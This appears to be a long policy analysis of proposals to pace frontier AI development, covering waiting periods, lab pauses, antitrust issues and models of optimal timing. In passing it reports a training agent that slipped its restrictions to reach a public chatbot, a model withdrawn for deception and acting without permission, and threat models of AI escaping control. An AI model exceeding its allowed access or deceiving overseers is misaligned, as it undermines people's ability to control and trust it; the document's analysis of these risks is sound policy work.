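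In September, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the second principle would let the government block an internal training run, not just a release. Together, the second and fifth principles come close to requiring a licence to train, which Parekh calls the most far-reaching idea in the essay. It would also need a regulator who could tell whether safeguards match a model's abilities, and outside testers have already failed to reach a verdict on OpenAI's Astra.

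OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would raise these limits as safeguards prove effective. Parekh notes that the proposal includes no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period would delay a new model's work on its successor, which could otherwise start the day the new model's training ends. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would study the new model during this time, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

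Suppose a developer needs *T* days to build a model with the help of the previous one, and has to wait *W* days before using each new model in this way. The number of generations a year is then

365 / (*T* + *W*)

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

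The wait matters more as models get faster at building their successors, because it limits the number of generations per year. A 90-day wait allows at most about four, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

It also prevents runaway acceleration. If the first successor takes 120 days and each new model then does the research twice as fast as the last, the building times of 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on never add up to more than 240 days. Without a wait, an unlimited number of generations would in theory fit into eight months. The developer would finish three models in the first year with a 60-day wait after each one, or nine with a 14-day wait.

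The calculation exaggerates the effect, since the developer could use an older model to start on the next one during the wait. More importantly, the rule limits how often AI improves itself but not how much it improves each time. Three very large steps could be more dangerous than nine small ones, and only the fifth principle addresses the size of the steps. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models are strong enough to trigger the wait, or a company might divide one big advance into several that each fell just short of triggering it.

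### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even two weeks prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are due to follow. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems. It is holding back new frontier models from general release until it gets better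 at detecting misuse. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including its strongest models yet on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages products for Anthropic's research division, told CNBC.

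Anthropic probably lost more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had likely given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Evaluators with full access could settle most of the doubts about the newer measures, which is a good reason to make such access compulsory.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming Astra model might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of its safety policy. The company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. After the two weeks, its largest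 planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. It also abandoned training of the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

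OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models a limited connection, so the precaution was sensible. OpenAI says it will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

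Between the two pauses and its next major release, OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such decisions as pacing.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two and remain a leader, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of several months while a competitor overtook it. Both were responses to a failure that had already happened, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them.

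### Would pacing stop too little?

Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. His co-sponsor Bernie Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and says people should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Ro Khanna, another member of Congress, had told Amodei in September to support a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

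Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short. Common Dreams quotes Yoon as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. This is a fair criticism of the waiting period, because a developer that now builds three generations a year could still speed up to four or six. But Yoon overlooks the power to block training runs, which a regulator could use to stop progress altogether.

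Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports most of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. He argues that a company that wanted to mislead the government could write a risk assessment that met the rules but revealed little. The main labs already test their models, so he thinks a new law would add something only if bad results had consequences. He also says that in practice companies haven't given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

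Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but that objection would not apply if they stopped too. If Amodei would still oppose the pause, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can build it safely.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes the essay but distrusts the company. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles a top priority. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists work for a strong bill will become clear in the next Congress.

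### Would it protect the leading companies?

Other critics think the plan goes too far and favours the companies. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to use regulation against competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged the company's leaders sincere. According to Freedom Bunker, Sacks made a different argument in September 2026, that nobody who really expects AI to threaten human survival should run a company building it.

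People can sincerely believe in rules that also make them richer, so sincerity doesn't settle the matter. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies couldn't afford the compliance costs, that open-weight models might suffer most, and that slower development would let unprofitable laboratories spend less without fear of being overtaken. It compares embedded evaluators to the published prices that railway cartels once demanded. Those prices exposed members who secretly undercut the others, and evaluators could likewise expose a laboratory that broke an agreement to slow down. The comparison is good because any effective check on a safety agreement would also help to police a cartel.

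The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how fast its research was accelerating.

The effect on competition would depend on which companies the law covered. If it covered only frontier models, a small company building ordinary products would face no waiting period. Among the covered companies, the leader would have the most to lose. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large share of its lead. But a newcomer that reached the frontier with an open-weight model would face tests and audits that older companies had helped design.

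Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process to keep officials from blocking models secretly or arbitrarily. Courts could help enforce this process, though a judge might struggle to second-guess an agency's warning of catastrophe.

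### Would rivals slow down too?

The best answer to companies that won't slow down voluntarily is an American law, which would bind Google and Meta as well as Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their own restraint. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

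It would not bind Chinese developers, who released new flagship models in nearly every month of 2026. Moonshot AI's latest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November.

An American developer that had to wait 60 days before each of two generations in a year would lose four months, more than half of a seven-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. Amodei also argues that export controls can hold China back in the meantime and that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Neither argument would support much longer waits without China's agreement.

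### The antitrust problem

A company is free to delay its own model. Antitrust law is stricter when competitors agree to delay theirs, because customers can end up with worse products or higher prices. But the laboratories need such an agreement if they are in a stag hunt, where each will hold back only if the others do.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case concerns 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs don't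 object to companies asking the government to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made one. Four days after the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models within minutes of each other, which would be unusual if the companies were colluding.

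In his September essay, Amodei had already asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials took no part in them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman had said in August that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

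Guidance could distinguish between warning a competitor about a security flaw, which helps customers, and agreeing with a competitor on a release date. The laboratories will need that distinction soon, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body early in 2027. A waiting period required by law would avoid most of the difficulty, since each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

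### Coordination between governments

The last step of Amodei's September plan has made the least progress. That month, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, and Trump still opposes global regulation of AI.

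Britain wants a broader agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact is still a proposal, and its announced subjects don't include a limit on the pace of AI development. But governments would need disclosure and independent checks before they could trust one another to keep to such a limit.

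## Which strategy is better under which assumptions

A global limit on AI would be very valuable if superintelligence is as hard to control as MIRI believes. If control is easy, the limit might mostly delay cures for diseases. Nobody knows yet which is true, but researchers have tried to work out which strategy would be best in each case.

### Two published comparisons

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares a race, a halt and Cooperative Development. Under Cooperative Development, several regulated developers build advanced AI under shared safety rules and use it to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous systems spread. This resembles pacing combined with resilience, so the paper includes no option as light as current American policy.

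They vary the difficulty of alignment and the time left until AI can do any economically or scientifically useful job that a person can do remotely. In simplified form, they prefer:

| Time left | Alignment easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Race, or a halt if time is extremely short | Race or halt | Halt |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with closer oversight, or a race | Halt |
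| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

When time is short, new laws and treaties may come too late. Attackers also have an advantage because they can act before society adopts defences. Martin and colleagues think a single well-run project could handle this better than many competing ones. But if nobody can align the system, it doesn't matter who wins the race. With 20 years or more, researchers might find a new approach to alignment, so continuing carefully is the better strategy even in the pessimistic column.

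These are three people's judgements, not the output of a model. The comparison also assumes that every strategy is feasible and that the reader starts indifferent between them, which Martin and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They think a halt would be the hardest of the three to get adopted.

The table is also less useful to a government that doesn't know which cell describes its situation. Suppose a government is 80% sure that alignment is easy. A race would end in catastrophe 5% of the time if the government is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. The overall risk of catastrophe is therefore 20%, and four fifths of it comes from the case the government considers unlikely. Uncertainty favours caution more than the table suggests.

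Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios by the harm each might cause:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Entrenched bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the halt scores 5, the threat of sabotage 8, and the other two 10 each. The halt still scores lowest without the first column, so the ranking could hold even if alignment is easy. The ranking depends much more on whether the halt works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the low ratings apply to a halt that governments have already implemented. If careful developers stopped and a secret project carried on, the risk of losing control could be higher than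 under pacing.

Both comparisons come from people who were already worried about catastrophe. MIRI favours a halt, and Katzke also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that a race is self-defeating. Neither comparison scores the benefits each strategy would delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't rated these scenarios and would probably object to doing so, since they don't think anyone can estimate such risks. But their arguments imply quite different ratings. They would presumably rate the risk of losing control as low under light regulation, because they expect people to stay in charge as AI spreads. They would rate a halt worse on misuse than Barnett and Scher do, because a government that relied on restricting models might neglect its other defences. They would probably also worry more about the power a halt gives its enforcers. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so it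 offers little basis for a rating on war.

Barnett and Scher assess light regulation roughly as it exists now, without the extra spending on resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. They doubt that such spending would be enough, because biological weapons look easier to build than to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

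### How much safety a year's delay must buy

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, unless it caused human extinction. Counting only people alive now, and counting their lives equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than roughly

*d* × (1 − *p*)

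where *d* is the share of people who die in a year and *p* is the chance of extinction if developers go ahead today. The second factor is there because going ahead saves the 60 million only if it goes well. When *p* is small, the threshold is about 0.7 percentage points.

Reducing the risk by that much is far easier when the risk is high. In a year, safety researchers would have to remove about a fifteenth of a 10% risk, but nearly three quarters of a 1% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and cares only about people now alive should therefore oppose almost any long delay, while someone who shares MIRI's figure of 90% should accept a year's delay for a reduction of less than 0.1 percentage points.

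The threshold also changes with the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and otherwise keeps *p* small:

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents every death | 0.73 points |
| It prevents half of them | 0.37 points |
| It prevents one in ten | 0.07 points |
| It gives each person it saves ten more years, and extinction would cost the average person 40 | Under 0.2 points |
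| 100 billion future people count as much as people alive now | 0.06 points |

Superintelligence is unlikely to prevent every death immediately. If clinical trials slow new medicines more than a shortage of ideas does, faster discovery would save fewer lives, so delay would do less harm. Counting future generations changes the threshold even more. A hundred billion people is only about 750 years of births at today's rate, and a longer future would push the threshold close to zero.

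The calculation assumes that a delay ends on time. If superintelligence could have extended the lives of people now alive by centuries, a permanent pause would be almost as bad for them as extinction. A 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent would then raise the threshold by nearly one percentage point, if only their interests count. The increase is much smaller for anyone who also counts future generations, because humanity would still exist and could later end the pause.

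A rival who doesn't wait can also cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose the leader could cut its risk from 10% to 5% by waiting a year, but a less careful rival, with a 20% risk, might finish first. If the probability that the rival finishes first is *q*, the average risk after waiting is 5% + 15% × *q*. Once we include the deaths during the delay, waiting is better only if *q* is below about 29%. A halt that bound the rival would lower *q*, which is why verification matters so much. This calculation leaves out any difference between living under the leader's government and the rival's, which supporters of a race would want to add.

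### Bostrom's case for moving quickly and pausing late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 model of AI races, has worked out the timing in more detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, when the only alternative is never launching it, raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction *x* satisfies

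(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't propose accepting a 97% risk, since waiting might reduce it. If safety work keeps reducing the risk at a steady rate, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. When the risk falls by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months for a 20% initial risk and 9.4 years for a 50% risk. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best even at a 95% initial risk, because waiting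 would only let more people die before the launch.

These delays depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, to match 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is 0.73%, because most people are young and die much later. Putting the actual rate into the formula changes the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to nearly 12 years. This is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is still years. The simple version of the model therefore weighs much less against a long pause than it first appears to.

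In a more detailed version, Bostrom splits the wait into the time before a powerful system is built and a deliberate pause before its full release. He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, then slows as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the system is five years away, safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year until then, and the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months after the system is built. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 16 months if it starts at 50%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then delay its full release.

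A short pause at that stage is similar to the waiting period Amodei proposes, although his would apply to every new frontier model. The short pause depends on researchers being able to study a finished superintelligence safely, an assumption MIRI rejects. If the system could already escape or deceive them, the danger would be greatest during the months when safety research is most productive.

Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A global prohibition is at greater risk of becoming permanent. He also warns that a pause with a national security exemption could move AI into secret military projects, and that pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause later. If ordinary medicine became able to slow ageing, however, it would be reasonable to wait much longer for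 safe superintelligence.

### The replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out future generations. He acknowledges that he reached a very different conclusion in 2003, when he counted them: even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it irresponsible to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed and put off the other half. He argues that most people would not accept a sizeable risk of everyone dying in return for a chance to live for a thousand years. Since building superintelligence would gamble with everyone's life, he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree to it first.

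On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the surgery comparison as an argument for acceleration and ignore the assumptions behind it. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one and was worth examining separately. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't answer the point about consent, because nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation.

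In Bostrom's model, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose by going ahead with superintelligence and less time to wait for it. A vote on it could therefore divide people by age and health, even if they agreed about the danger.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk economic growth can justify. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so in this example society should continue using AI.

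If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12% and society should stop at once. So a small change in an unknown number reverses the answer, and Jones says he made up both percentages.

Even if the extinction risk from using AI is 1% a year, society shouldn't use it indefinitely, because as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly this happens depends on a measure of risk aversion. When the measure is 1, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. When it is 2, even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a large risk of extinction, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

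Longer lives would change this. People can get tired of extra consumption, but a treatment that keeps them alive is the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Jones finds that large risks can then become acceptable, even for someone who cares a lot about the future. Together with Bostrom's paper, this suggests that the strongest argument against a long halt is the medical progress it would delay, since an economic boom on its own would justify much less risk.

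Jones's main model doesn't let society pause and resume later with safer AI. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) adds that option, along with economic growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is worthwhile for some of the values tested.

### The strategies under the same assumptions

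The next table shows how three of the disputed facts bear on each strategy. Cells marked "J" rest on judgement. The others follow fairly directly from how each strategy is supposed to work.

| | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | Progress slow | Progress fast | Verification feasible | Verification not feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary technology** | Good, if defences limit misuse (J) | Poor, if a system escapes control inside a laboratory (J) | Good: institutions have time to adapt | Poor: defences spread too slowly (J) | Little difference | Little difference |
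| **Race** | Better, but the winner may abuse its power (J) | Fails: nobody can control the prize | Poor: a lead of months is worth little | A lead is worth more, but leaves less time for safety (J) | Less needed, because a treaty could work (J) | Better than a treaty rivals would break (J) |
| **Halt** | Costly for people now alive (J) | Good, if it works | Less urgent (J) | Urgent, but hard to negotiate in time (J) | Good | Fails against determined cheats |
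| **Threat of sabotage** | Discourages domination, but risks war (J) | Buys time, but risks war (J) | Rivals have time to notice and respond | May act too late | More stable | Fails: rivals can't sabotage a project they can't find |
| **Pacing** | Good: cheap insurance (J) | Too weak, unless it turns into a halt | Makes little difference | Useful: a waiting period delays more generations of AI | Can include rivals | Lasts only as long as the lead |

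If alignment is easy and progress is slow, there is a strong case for governing AI as an ordinary technology, because a halt would lead to deaths and prevent little harm. If alignment is hard and inspectors can verify compliance, a halt is the best option even for a country that is ahead. The race looks best when alignment is easy, progress is fast and treaties are unenforceable, although someone would still have to keep the winner from becoming a tyrant.

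No strategy works well if alignment is hard, progress is fast and verification is impossible. A race would end in loss of control, some developers would evade a halt, and pacing would gain a few months. Governments could best use those months to make verification possible.

Verification is also the only one of the three facts that governments can change fairly predictably by spending money. Alignment might turn out to be easy or hard whatever they spend, but they can pay for inspectors, chip registers and better locks on chips.

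### Measures that suit several strategies

A government can act before it settles all this. Compulsory incident reporting would help ordinary regulators find faulty products, help the leader of a race see whether its systems were misbehaving, and supply the evidence needed for a treaty. Better defences against computer attacks and pandemics would be useful even under a halt, because people could still misuse existing models.

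Protecting AI models from theft helps nearly every strategy, including a halt, which is harder to enforce if stolen models are circulating. The main exception is threatening sabotage, which depends on imperfect security.

Barnett and Scher listed about 400 research questions and marked the scenarios in which the most important ones matter. Finding out how much compute frontier AI will need is useful in every scenario. They also think work on measuring what each country's AI can do would help both a national project and a halt.

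Spending on safety research may be the least controversial measure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that US agencies commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. After accounting for how effective the spending might be, he finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations are ignored. That would be roughly $290 billion a year for the United States.

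The exceptions are cases where the risk is very low and the spending does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much safety an extra billion dollars buys, and the field might struggle to spend hundreds of billions well. But people can accept the argument without first agreeing on a race, a halt or ordinary regulation.

### Choices that close off others

Some strategies are easier to leave than others. Martin and colleagues think a country that starts with regulated, cooperative development can later switch to a race, or to a halt by gradually tightening the rules. Leaving a race is much harder, because by then rivals have started their own projects and trust one another less. Governments could move from a halt back to cautious development, though a compute overhang could make the restart dangerous. Martin and colleagues consider a switch from a halt to a race infeasible.

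Ordinary regulation can close off options too, because nobody can recall a published model and a halt gets harder to enforce as training needs fewer chips. So a government that wants to be able to halt later has to start tracking chips early.
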